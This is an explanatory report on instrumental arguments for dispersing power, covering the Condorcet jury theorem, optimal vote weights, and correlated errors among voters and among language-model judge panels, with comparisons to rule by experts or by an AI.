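# Epistemic and error-correction arguments for dispersing power

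## What the arguments claim and what they compare

Arguments for dispersing power hold that a society decides better, or recovers from its mistakes more easily, when many people share in deciding than when one person or a small group decides alone. Power counts as dispersed when many actors hold votes, decision rights or vetoes that no single actor can take away. Elections, federalism, independent courts and two-chamber legislatures all disperse power. Some of the arguments, which philosophers call epistemic, are about finding the right answer in the first place. Others are about error correction, which means noticing a bad decision, making it known, contesting it and reversing it.

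Both kinds of argument are instrumental, meaning they defend an arrangement by its results. Another tradition holds that sharing power is valuable in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Democracy* groups the main versions of that view under liberty, equality and public justification (the idea that laws need reasons every citizen could accept). American voting rights illustrate the difference. When African Americans regained the vote in 1965, they were able to secure many more benefits from the state than before. An instrumental defender of the vote would cite those benefits, while someone who values an equal vote for its own sake would call the earlier exclusion wrong even if the benefits had never come.

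This report examines only the instrumental case, which is more vulnerable than the case from liberty. On the liberty view, a people has a right to govern itself badly, much as a person has a right to make some bad choices about their own life, so the existence of a better decision-maker would not undermine that view. By contrast, the philosopher Cristina Lafont observes that anyone who defends democracy purely by the quality of its decisions is committed to epistocracy, rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly, and to democracy only as long as it decides best. There is still a good reason to make the instrumental case. Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, argues that democrats who answer efficient authoritarian rivals by reasserting the intrinsic value of popular rule help their critics, because they seem to admit that faith in the people is all they have.

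Hannon, in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, distinguishes two claims. The first is that a political system must tend to decide well to be legitimate, and the second is that democracies do tend to decide well. An epistemic democrat accepts both, while someone who accepts the first but doubts the second has a reason to want epistocracy. Someone who rejects the first can remain a democrat whether or not they accept the second. Nearly all the theorems and evidence about voting, expertise and autocracy bear on the second claim.

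An early version of the idea appears in the third book of Aristotle's *Politics*, which likens the many to a feast with many contributors and to one person with many feet, hands and senses. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of majority voting in 1785, and John Stuart Mill defended free discussion as a way of exchanging error for truth in *On Liberty* (1859). Two works from 1945 moved the argument away from voting. Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* dealt with how to remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, dealt with knowledge that no central planner possesses. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, traces "epistemic democracy" as a school to a 1985 conference at the California Institute of Technology, where Joshua Cohen and others answered the political scientist William Riker,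 who thought the notion of a popular will incoherent. Schwartzberg also warns against citing earlier thinkers selectively; Mill, for example, wanted extra votes for the educated.

### A right answer to find

To compare decisions, the epistemic arguments assume an independent standard of correctness, meaning that which decision is right does not depend on how anyone made it. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, calls theories built on this assumption the standard account. In an example of Peter's that Hannon discusses, a town must decide whether to build a bridge, and the only question is whether the bridge will stand. That question has a right answer that no vote can change. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives a contrasting example, the choice of a site for a new ballpark. People's preferences may be all there is to go on there, and counting them settles the matter without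 revealing an independent right answer.

Much of politics mixes questions of fact with questions about ends. A legislator comparing two welfare bills may want to know which one would lift more people above the poverty line, and that question has a factual answer even if nobody knows it yet. Whether reducing poverty matters more than reducing fraud is a question about ends. Schwartzberg points out that if most democratic argument is over ends, models of collective prediction will not help it much.

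Cohen gave the epistemic view its usual form in 1986. On this view, there is an independent standard, such as justice or the common good, and a vote expresses the voter's belief about what that standard requires, which may differ from what the voter personally wants. People also adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe, since another person's considered opinion is itself some evidence. Two centuries earlier, Rousseau had concluded from similar premises that citizens learn from losing a vote that they were mistaken about the general will.

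Many democrats refuse to rely on the premise that political questions have correct answers. The political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson think that in most political disputes there is no fact to discover. Jeremy Waldron allows that there may be objective values, but argues that until they can be known in a way that ends disagreement, people have only opinions about them, and those opinions should be counted equally. Schwartzberg broadly agrees with Waldron and proposes that we still see citizens as judges but drop the standard their judgments are supposed to track. Estlund defends an epistemic element in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, but notes the worry that if some answers are correct, some people are presumably better at finding them, and the next step is to put those people in charge. That worry explains why a democrat might dislike the premise, but it doesn't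 show that the premise is false.

Peter raises a harder objection, which Hannon sets out as the authority dilemma. It holds that the epistemic case for voting fails whether or not anyone has recognised authority on the question. If the town has an engineer whom everyone knows to be competent, the town should follow the engineer, and a vote on the bridge is pointless or dangerous. If nobody has recognised authority, nobody can check whether the voters tend to get it right either, so the claim that they do has no support.

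Hannon thinks the second half of the dilemma is too quick, and the reply seems right, within limits. Observers can test a procedure on cases where success is uncontroversial and extrapolate to others. Estlund's own list of uncontroversial failures includes war, famine, economic collapse and genocide. Observers can also ask whether a decision improved on what came before, which is easier than asking whether it was the best available. In an example from the political theorist Felix Gerlsbeck, people who disagree about whether a stimulus or a tax cut would do more for a stagnant economy can still agree later that growth picked up. So the standard is most reliable for judging whether a government avoided disaster, and becomes less reliable as the outcomes being judged get better.

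The arguments depend on the standard to different degrees. The case for majority voting requires that the questions on the ballot have right answers, whereas the case for removable rulers requires only that some governments are bad enough to be worth removing. Popper (1988), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies Revisited*, disclaims any faith in the wisdom of majorities: "We do not even say that it will usually be right." If a good record on checkable questions is weak evidence about how well voters handle contested ones, the same is true for a very capable AI.

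### Four kinds of power to share

Writers on dispersed power often have different powers in mind, and an argument for sharing one need not support sharing another.

A vote gives its holder a small share in a single decision that binds everyone. The right to decide a local matter gives its holder full control of a smaller decision, so two towns can try different policies at the same time and compare the results. A veto can only stop a change, so rules that require near-unanimity favour the status quo, whether or not it deserves it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the trade-off: as a decision requires more people's consent, each person runs less risk of harm from decisions made without their consent, but the work of reaching any decision grows very large. The power to remove rulers leaves policy to the rulers and lets others judge them afterwards.

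In practice, these powers are sometimes held separately. Aristotle reports that Solon let poor Athenians elect magistrates and call them to account but kept them from holding office individually. Mill wanted a representative assembly to air grievances and criticise the government, and a small expert commission to draft the laws. Bagg gives two modern cases. A government department in a democracy is centralised inside, but an election can change who its officials answer to. Science has no elections, but it has many laboratories and universities, so a dissenter shut out of one may find a place in another. Both can go wrong for a long time but have some means of correction. In the political meritocracy Bagg argues against, leaders would run a centralised state and choose their own successors, which would remove both means.

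The clause "that no single actor can take away" matters because a ruler can consult thousands of people, let provinces experiment and hold opinion polls without giving up any power. The political theorist Daniel A. Bell, whose defence of the Chinese model is Bagg's main target, argues that a competent hierarchy can borrow whatever is useful in experiment and deliberation, and can spread a successful experiment to the whole country faster than a federation can. Showing that many people know useful things is therefore not enough to justify dispersing power. The argument must also explain why those people need rights that the ruler cannot revoke, when the ruler could simply ask them what they know.

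Six mechanisms carry the instrumental case:

- Large majorities are almost always right if each voter is a little more likely to be right than wrong and the voters err independently, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem.
- People who approach a problem in different ways get stuck in different places, so a mixed group can sometimes keep going where a team of similar experts stops.
- Much of the knowledge that a good decision needs belongs to people on the spot, who can act on it more easily than they can report it.
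- When citizens can dismiss a government without violence, its mistakes need not outlast it.
- Rulers who cannot punish the bearers of bad news hear more of it.
- Any set of values may turn out to be wrong, and sharing power among people with different values avoids staking everything on one set.

### The rivals

An instrumental argument for dispersing power always compares it with an alternative, and the strength of the argument depends on which alternative that is. Dispersed power has four distinct alternatives.

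The oldest alternative to dispersed power is a single human ruler. Plato's ideal was the philosopher-king, wise and of good character. Thomas Hobbes based his case for monarchy on the defects of democracy. He argued that no individual in a democracy makes much difference to the outcome, so nobody feels responsible for it, and that politicians get ahead by making loud and divisive appeals.

A council of experts is the usual form of epistocracy. Bell's meritocracy is a stronger version than Mill's scheme of extra votes for the educated, which is mild because every rational adult would keep at least one vote. The best-known reply to epistocracy is the demographic objection, which holds that any test of expertise is likely to select people from similar backgrounds, and that their shared biases may do more harm than their knowledge does good.

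The third rival is a human ruler with a superhuman AI as adviser. The AI may know far more than any cabinet, but the ruler chooses what to ask it, what to do with the answer and which goals to pursue. Judges already consult AI on a small scale, according to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). The American federal judge Kevin Newsom has used it for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes, and a judge who does the same may have no duty to tell anyone. But judges work under appeal courts and published law, while the ruler in this comparison has no higher authority to answer to.

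The last case is rule by an AI. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively. Because this definition assumes the AI is more accurate, a defender of dispersed power has to argue about something else, such as whether anyone could tell that an actual system met the definition, or what would happen if it stopped meeting it. Donahue contends that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI epistocracy. The demographic objection would certainly need restating, since an AI belongs to no social class, though the people who build it do. Donahue still opposes AI rule because it would leave a people too little chance to build its own record of moral achievement. That objection applies however good the AI's decisions are, so it falls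 outside the instrumental case.

A fair comparison also has to give both sides the same technology. If a ruler can consult a superhuman AI adviser, in principle so can voters, legislators, courts and town councils. Comparing an autocrat who has such an AI with an electorate that doesn't would mostly measure the value of the AI rather than the effect of how power is distributed.

Most of the premises behind the six mechanisms began as observations about people, who know little outside their own lives, make uneven guesses about public affairs and tell the powerful what they want to hear. A few are more general, such as the premise that any judge might hold mistaken values. The question for each argument is therefore which premises depend on human limits and which would still hold for judges far better than humans.

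## Majority voting and the Condorcet jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem of 1785 states precisely when a group judges better than an individual. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct regardless of what the group decides. Each voter has the same probability p of voting for the correct option, called the voter's competence, and p is above one half. The votes are independent, so knowing whether one voter was right doesn't help predict whether another was. The option with more votes wins, and the number of voters is odd to rule out ties. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1 as that number goes to infinity.

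In a group of N voters, a correct decision needs at least m = (N + 1)/2 correct votes. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the probability as a sum over every winning count h:

P(N) = Σ C(N, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(N − h), for h = m, m + 1, …, N

C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose which h voters are right. With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. This probability rises to about 0.75 with 11 such voters and about 0.98 with 101.

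| Competence of each voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |

When p is below one half, extra voters make the majority less reliable, and a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong. Rodriguez and Watkins (2009), in *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective*, call this the theorem's "dark side". When p is exactly one half, the majority is no more reliable than a coin toss, however many people vote.

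### Why the errors cancel

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A single toss is often wrong, but over many tosses the share of correct ones settles near p. Among 101 voters with p = 0.6, the expected share of correct votes is 60 per cent and the standard deviation is just under 5 percentage points, so the majority is wrong only when the share falls about two or more standard deviations below its expected value. With 10,001 voters, the standard deviation is about half a point, so the share would have to fall about twenty standard deviations. The larger group's majority is more reliable, even though each voter is no more accurate, because chance errors average out and leave the slight bias towards the truth.

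Adding two voters can change the group's decision only if it had a one-vote margin. The newcomers correct the decision if the correct side was one vote behind and both vote correctly, and they spoil it if the correct side was one vote ahead and both vote incorrectly. The probabilities of these two changes are in the ratio p to 1 − p, so each addition of two voters helps on balance whenever p is above one half.

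A larger group can therefore make up for weaker individual judgment, but it may have to be much larger. A formula that Grofman and colleagues report implies that halving the voters' edge over chance means about four times as many voters are needed for the same reliability. For example, a group whose members are each right with probability 0.55 must be about four times as large as one whose members are each right with probability 0.6.

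### Unequal judges and the weights they deserve

Real voters differ in competence. The theorem's second conclusion still largely holds: if average competence stays above one half by some fixed amount, a large enough independent group is almost certain to be right. The first conclusion no longer holds, because a new member may be much worse than the existing ones. A small group can also be wrong more often than right even when its average competence is above one half. Grofman and colleagues give the example of one infallible voter and two who are each right with probability 0.28. Their average competence is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48 per cent of the time because the two weak voters can outvote the infallible one.

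Equal votes are wasteful when some judges are known to be better, and there is an exact answer to how much more a better judge's vote should count. Suppose both options start out equally likely. A vote for option A from a judge of competence p is p/(1 − p) times as probable if A is correct as it is if B is correct, so by Bayes' theorem the vote multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p). When the judges are independent, their factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The rule most likely to be right therefore gives each judge the weight

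w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and chooses the side with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this result to a 1982 paper by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, and remark that of its usual simplifying assumptions only independence is truly restrictive.

Grofman and colleagues illustrate the gain from weighting votes with a panel of five judges, two of whom are each right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. A simple majority of the five is right about 88 per cent of the time, which is worse than one of the better judges acting alone. The optimal weights raise the figure to about 93 per cent, because the two better judges decide the outcome when they agree and a majority of the other three decides it when they disagree.

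The same formula shows how much weight a vastly superior judge should have against a crowd. A judge who is right 999 times in 1,000 has a weight of ln(999), about 6.9, while a voter who is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln(1.5), about 0.41. If the judge disagrees with a majority of such voters, the judge's opinion should prevail unless the majority's margin is at least 18 votes. Only the net margin matters, so 518 votes against 500 carry the same weight as 18 against none.

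Making the judge more accurate has a limited effect on this, because the judge's weight grows with the logarithm of the odds of being right. A judge who errs once in a billion cases has a weight of about 20.7, and a margin of 52 independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6 would still outweigh that judge. In a national electorate of such voters, the expected margin would be in the millions.

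The voters do need to be numerous. Seventeen of them could never overrule the judge at 0.999 even if they were unanimous, so under the optimal rule their votes would never change the outcome. If a community had to choose between the judge alone and a simple majority of voters at 0.6, it would need about 235 voters to match the judge's accuracy. Still, superhuman accuracy alone does not make a large group of voters useless, though a failure of independence would. Eighteen people who all trusted the same mistaken report may provide hardly more information than one of them, and voters whose evidence the judge has already taken into account add nothing to the judge's verdict.

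### Estimating who is competent

The optimal weights depend on the judges' competences, which the group doesn't know in advance. Berend and Kontorovich consider judges with track records of various lengths and show that, without that knowledge, no single rule for turning track records into decisions is best in every case. When the records are long, the group can get close to the optimal weights. When they are very short, the cautious rule Berend and Kontorovich analyse can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

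The weights may also be wrong if the people assigning them are poor judges. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models an assessor of competence q as perceiving an expert of competence p to have competence qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is also how often the two would agree. An assessor at 0.6 would therefore perceive the judge at 0.999 as having a competence of 0.5998. That assessor would give the judge a weight of about 0.40 and an ordinary voter at 0.6 a weight of about 0.08, so a margin of six votes would overrule the judge, whereas the correct weights would require a margin of 18. In this model, people of modest ability can tell that a much better judge is better, but they badly underestimate by how much.

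Groups can sometimes estimate their members' competence without an answer key. Scott Feld proved that, if people answer independently, one can infer a person's competence from how often they agree with the majority, so one could mark a true-or-false exam by comparing each paper with the most popular answers. This partly answers the worry that nobody can check voters' reliability where no authority exists. But the method still assumes that the majority is usually right. If most people were wrong on some class of questions, the best judge would disagree with them most often and get the lowest mark.

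### Whether voters do better than a coin

The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that voters are right more than half the time. Many economists and political scientists have thought this condition is easy to meet because ignorance is harmless if it is random. Suppose 99 per cent of an electorate know nothing and choose at random between two candidates, while 1 per cent are fully informed. Each candidate gets about 49.5 per cent of the vote from the uninformed, so the informed 1 per cent decide the winner. Political economists call this the miracle of aggregation.

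The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, accepts the arithmetic and cites cases where something similar works. The average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was off by one pound, and the most popular answer among studio audiences of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* was correct 91 per cent of the time. Caplan objects that voters' mistakes about policy tend to be in the same direction. He writes in a shorter version, Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), "They do not cancel each other out; they compound." Even a slight bias can undo the miracle of aggregation. If the uninformed 99 per cent choose the wrong candidate 50.6 per cent of the time, instead of the 50 per cent expected from blind guessing, the expected share of correct votes drops below half, and a large enough electorate will almost certainly choose wrongly.

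Caplan's evidence comes from a survey that asked 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates the same questions about the economy. Compared with the economists, the public underrated markets and dealings with foreigners, equated prosperity with employment, and was too pessimistic about economic conditions. Economists are richer and more secure than most people, which could have biased their answers, so Caplan estimated what someone with average income, job security and politics would believe if that person had a doctorate in economics. Self-interest explained less than 20 per cent of the gap, and adjusting for ideology seemed to widen it slightly.

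This is good evidence that the public and economists disagree systematically. It is weaker evidence that p is below one half on the questions voters face, because the survey measured beliefs about the economy and elections also depend on other things. The choice of beliefs matters too. *Economics and voter irrationality*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes it as surprising that Caplan's main complaints about the public omit opportunity cost and externalities (the costs or benefits that a transaction has for outsiders). A voter who overlooks pollution and similar costs would tend to trust markets too much, the opposite of the bias Caplan reports.

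Even if Caplan is right, it doesn't follow that one person should rule. Caplan thinks democracy's failings are much less serious than those of totalitarian regimes, and he recommends relying less on voting and more on markets. Markets also disperse power, by leaving each person in charge of a smaller decision, so his objection counts against voting but not against every way of sharing power.

Competence also depends on the wording of the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel that must judge whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if 2.3 is the true figure, the evidence will probably fit nearby figures as well, so a sensible panellist may well vote no. When the correct answer is yes, competence can therefore easily fall below one half, and a larger panel is then more likely to be wrong. Yet the panellists' overall record on such questions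 will look excellent, since "no" is nearly always correct. Whoever writes the ballot could therefore push competence below one half, without misinforming anyone, by asking people to accept or reject one very specific claim.

### How likely the theorem is to apply

Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks how likely an electorate is to satisfy the theorem's conclusion before anyone has evidence about its voters. In the model, each voter's competence is drawn at random from a distribution between 0 and 1. If the distribution averages exactly one half, favouring neither competence nor incompetence, the probability that majority accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows is zero. If the average is above one half, majority accuracy is certain to approach 1, and if it is below one half, majority accuracy is certain to approach 0.

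Luck in the vote count grows in proportion to the square root of the number of voters. For the majority in a large group to become almost certain to be right, the voters' combined edge over chance has to grow faster than that. In the unbiased case, where competences are drawn from around one half, the combined edge is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and its typical size grows only at the same rate as the luck, so it never outgrows the luck for good.

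Romaniega Sancho concludes that nobody should invoke the theorem without strong evidence of competence. That seems right, although the result provides little evidence about whether actual voters are competent. It depends on an average competence of exactly one half, and raising the average to 0.501 changes the probability that the theorem applies from zero to one. It also depends on drawing each voter's competence separately. If all voters share one unknown competence, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the theorem has a one in two chance of applying.

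Romaniega Sancho proposes weighting votes, with weights that start at one and rise with competence to some maximum, allowing for errors of measurement. The logarithmic weights would be awkward in an election because they would be negative for anyone with p below one half, reversing that person's vote. If the proposed weights track competence well enough and the maximum is high enough, the majority becomes reliable even in an electorate that leans towards error, provided that some share of voters are better than chance. This resembles Mill's extra votes for the educated. It also gives considerable power to whoever measures competence, and the argument for equal votes rests partly on the difficulty of measuring it. Estlund grants that some people judge better than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt.

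### Asking less of voters

Defenders of the theorem have mostly replied by weakening its assumptions. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) explain in *More, better or different?*, reviewing earlier results, that the theorem still holds if the average edge over one half shrinks as the electorate grows, so long as it shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the number of voters. A million independent voters with an average competence of 0.501 would choose correctly about 98 per cent of the time. This is a strong reply to the objection that voters know very little, but it does not answer Caplan, whose objection is that average competence is below one half.

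With more than two options, a large group can be reliable even if each voter is right less than half the time. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed that the option with the most votes is almost certain to be correct in a large group if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. For example, it is enough for each voter to have a 40 per cent chance of choosing the right answer and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of two wrong ones. The result still assumes that voters choose independently and are equally competent.

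A more realistic version of the theorem lets competence vary from question to question. People do well when the available evidence points towards the truth, and badly when it misleads them. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann require only that competence be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. Suppose each voter has a 0.7 chance of being right on seven questions in ten and a 0.3 chance on the other three. One voter is then right 58 per cent of the time, and a majority of three about 61 per cent. The majority in a very large group is right 70 per cent of the time, and adding voters can't improve on that, because the majority is reliably wrong on the misleading questions. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but they no longer approach infallibility. This version gives democrats a more believable theorem, but it also makes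 it easier for a judge who can see through the misleading evidence to outperform the majority.

### Improving the voters or letting some abstain

All of these versions treat a voter's competence as given. Discussion can raise competence, because people share evidence and arguments that others lacked, but it can also spread an error through the whole group. Group size may also affect competence, because members of a very large body may feel less responsible and put less effort into judging.

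Arrhenius and Markström model competence that grows with study. Everyone starts with a one-half chance of being right and improves at a steady rate, and a fixed amount of study time goes either to one person or in equal parts to three. If the full time would bring one person to 0.8, three people with a third of it each reach only 0.6, and their majority is right 65 per cent of the time, less often than the single person. To gain any advantage, members of the trio must learn more than twice as fast as someone working alone, and to keep that advantage however much time is available, they must learn at least three times as fast. A mixed committee might manage this. In one of the paper's examples, a railway engineer planning a bridge can quickly dismiss unworkable designs because a geologist is present. The model suits a committee on a salary budget better than an electorate, because stopping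 some citizens from voting would not give the others more time to study.

Another approach is to let weak judges abstain. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, models agents with fixed competence who learn how competent they are. Each agent answers a series of practice questions, finds out privately whether each answer was right, and updates an estimate of its own competence. It votes on the final question only if it is confident enough that its competence exceeds one half. An agent that started with no opinion about its competence and got three answers right and two wrong would be about 65 per cent confident of this, so it would vote if the threshold were 50 per cent but abstain if it were 75 per cent.

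Abstention can make a majority much more likely to be right. Suppose 60 voters each have a 0.45 chance of being right, 41 each have a 0.7 chance, and all vote independently. A majority of all 101 is right about 86 per cent of the time, but if the 60 abstain, the figure rises above 99 per cent. This gain does not require taking away anyone's right to vote or having an official rank citizens.

Learning when to abstain is hard for voters because they seldom find out whether their choice at an election was correct, and Romaniega Sancho notes that people usually overestimate how often they are right. Karge has groups of language models in mind, which developers can test on thousands of questions with known answers. Such models could learn when to abstain far more easily than citizens could, provided the practice questions resemble the one they will vote on.

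## Shared mistakes among voters and among AI models

The least realistic premise of Condorcet's theorem is that voters judge independently. The premise that they are right more often than a coin flip is debatable, but voters read the same newspapers, trust the same commentators and talk to each other before they vote, so one false report can mislead many of them at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reviews research in which just seeing other people's predictions made a group's opinions less varied and its combined answer less accurate.

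### Following an opinion leader

A standard model of this problem has each voter copy an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise rely on private judgment. If the voters' private judgments and the leader's are each right with probability p, a voter is right with probability p + π(1 − p) when the leader is right and p(1 − π) when the leader is wrong. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that the correlation between any two votes is then π².

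Even a small correlation between votes can remove a large electorate's advantage over a single person. Suppose the leader and each voter, judging alone, are right with probability 0.6, but voters copy the leader one time in five. The correlation between any two votes is only 0.04. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.48, so the majority in a very large electorate will almost certainly be wrong too. Overall, the electorate is right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than the leader alone.

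The threshold is π = 1 − 1/(2p), which is one in six for these voters. If they copy less often than that, a large majority will overrule a mistaken leader. Less competent voters are much easier to mislead. If a million voters at 0.501 each copied a leader once in 250 decisions, the majority would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time when the leader was wrong. So the reply that a tiny edge over chance is enough for a large electorate depends almost entirely on voters deciding independently.

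### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as a given group of correlated ones. For k independent judges of competence p, the share of correct votes has variance p(1 − p)/k. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. An independent group with the same variance would have

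k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

members. As k grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Average correlation r | 3 judges | 9 judges | 101 judges | 1,000,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Correlation between votes makes it harder for a crowd to match a superior judge. Even an average correlation of 0.005 limits an electorate of any size to the equivalent of 200 independent votes. By this measure, a whole nation of voters who are each right with probability 0.6 would fall short of the 235 needed to match a judge who is right with probability 0.999.

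The formula describes how widely the vote share varies, which isn't quite the same as how often the majority is right. In the opinion-leader example, a correlation of 0.04 limits the electorate to the equivalent of 25 independent votes. If 25 independent voters each had a 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority would be right about 85 per cent of the time, but the majority in the example is right only 60 per cent of the time.

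*Odds Law* (2026) gives the exact condition under which adding voters fails to eliminate error. As a group grows, its majority's error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances push each member's chance of being right below one half. If a common news source only moves that chance between 0.55 and 0.65, the majority still converges on the truth as the group grows. If the source sometimes lowers it to 0.45, the majority will tend to be wrong on those occasions, however many people vote.

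In a common statistical model, some error always remains. Each judge's verdict depends on a shared factor and a private one, both following a bell curve, and the shared factor is occasionally bad enough to mislead most of the group. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give the error rate of an infinitely large majority in this model as

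Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the judges' underlying scores. This ρ is usually higher than the correlation r between their recorded errors. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code, and found an average ρ of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. At that level, judges who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time as an infinite committee.

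### Nine AI judges worth two

Developers often use language models to grade other models' output, and some use a panel in the hope that its members will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

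The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For nine models, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes, which matches Kohli's figure. Adding more such judges could not raise the number of effective votes above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, 5.1 per cent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent.

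Kohli tried several remedies. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number to 1.93, partly because the panel was smaller and partly because the best models tended to fail on the same items. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies.

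Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of questions. This comparison favours people. The human majority defines the correct answer, so a large enough human panel cannot be wrong. Some of the models' "errors" may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel of models was worth only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed.

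### Different companies, similar errors

Larger surveys of models also find shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

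Shared errors can outweigh the benefit of asking several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote could not reliably identify the correct answer. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

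An average correlation can also hide the most dangerous failures, those in which every judge is wrong at once. If three judges are each wrong on half of all questions, and no two judges' errors are correlated, all three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. The pairwise correlations would be zero in both cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for such joint failures among 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent.

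The form of the question mattered too. On graduate-level science questions, Chen found practically no joint failures when the models chose from a list of answers. When they had to write their own answers, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. These numbers are small, but political questions are usually closer to the second kind, because governments don't choose from a list that is sure to include the right policy.

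As AI models become more accurate, they may share fewer mistakes in total even if a larger proportion of their mistakes are shared. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones. If a model's error rate fell from 20 to 2 per cent while the shared proportion of its errors rose from half to nine-tenths, shared errors would still fall from 10 per cent of all questions to 1.8 per cent. People who relied on such models would be better off on average, but a second model would rarely catch the remaining mistakes.

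### Forecasts and the people who read them

Spiro studied forecasting, which is closer to the work of government. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with already known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro says that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the formula gives 1.2 for three such models and 1.3 as the upper limit for any number of them.

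These correlations overstate how similarly the models reason, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two forecasters knew nothing and independently picked numbers scattered around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86 on questions where half the answers were "yes". All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports another shared bias, which is that every model tested tended to predict scientific advances later than they happened.

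Spiro then asked whether the models' biases had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and experienced forecasters are probably harder to sway than most people.

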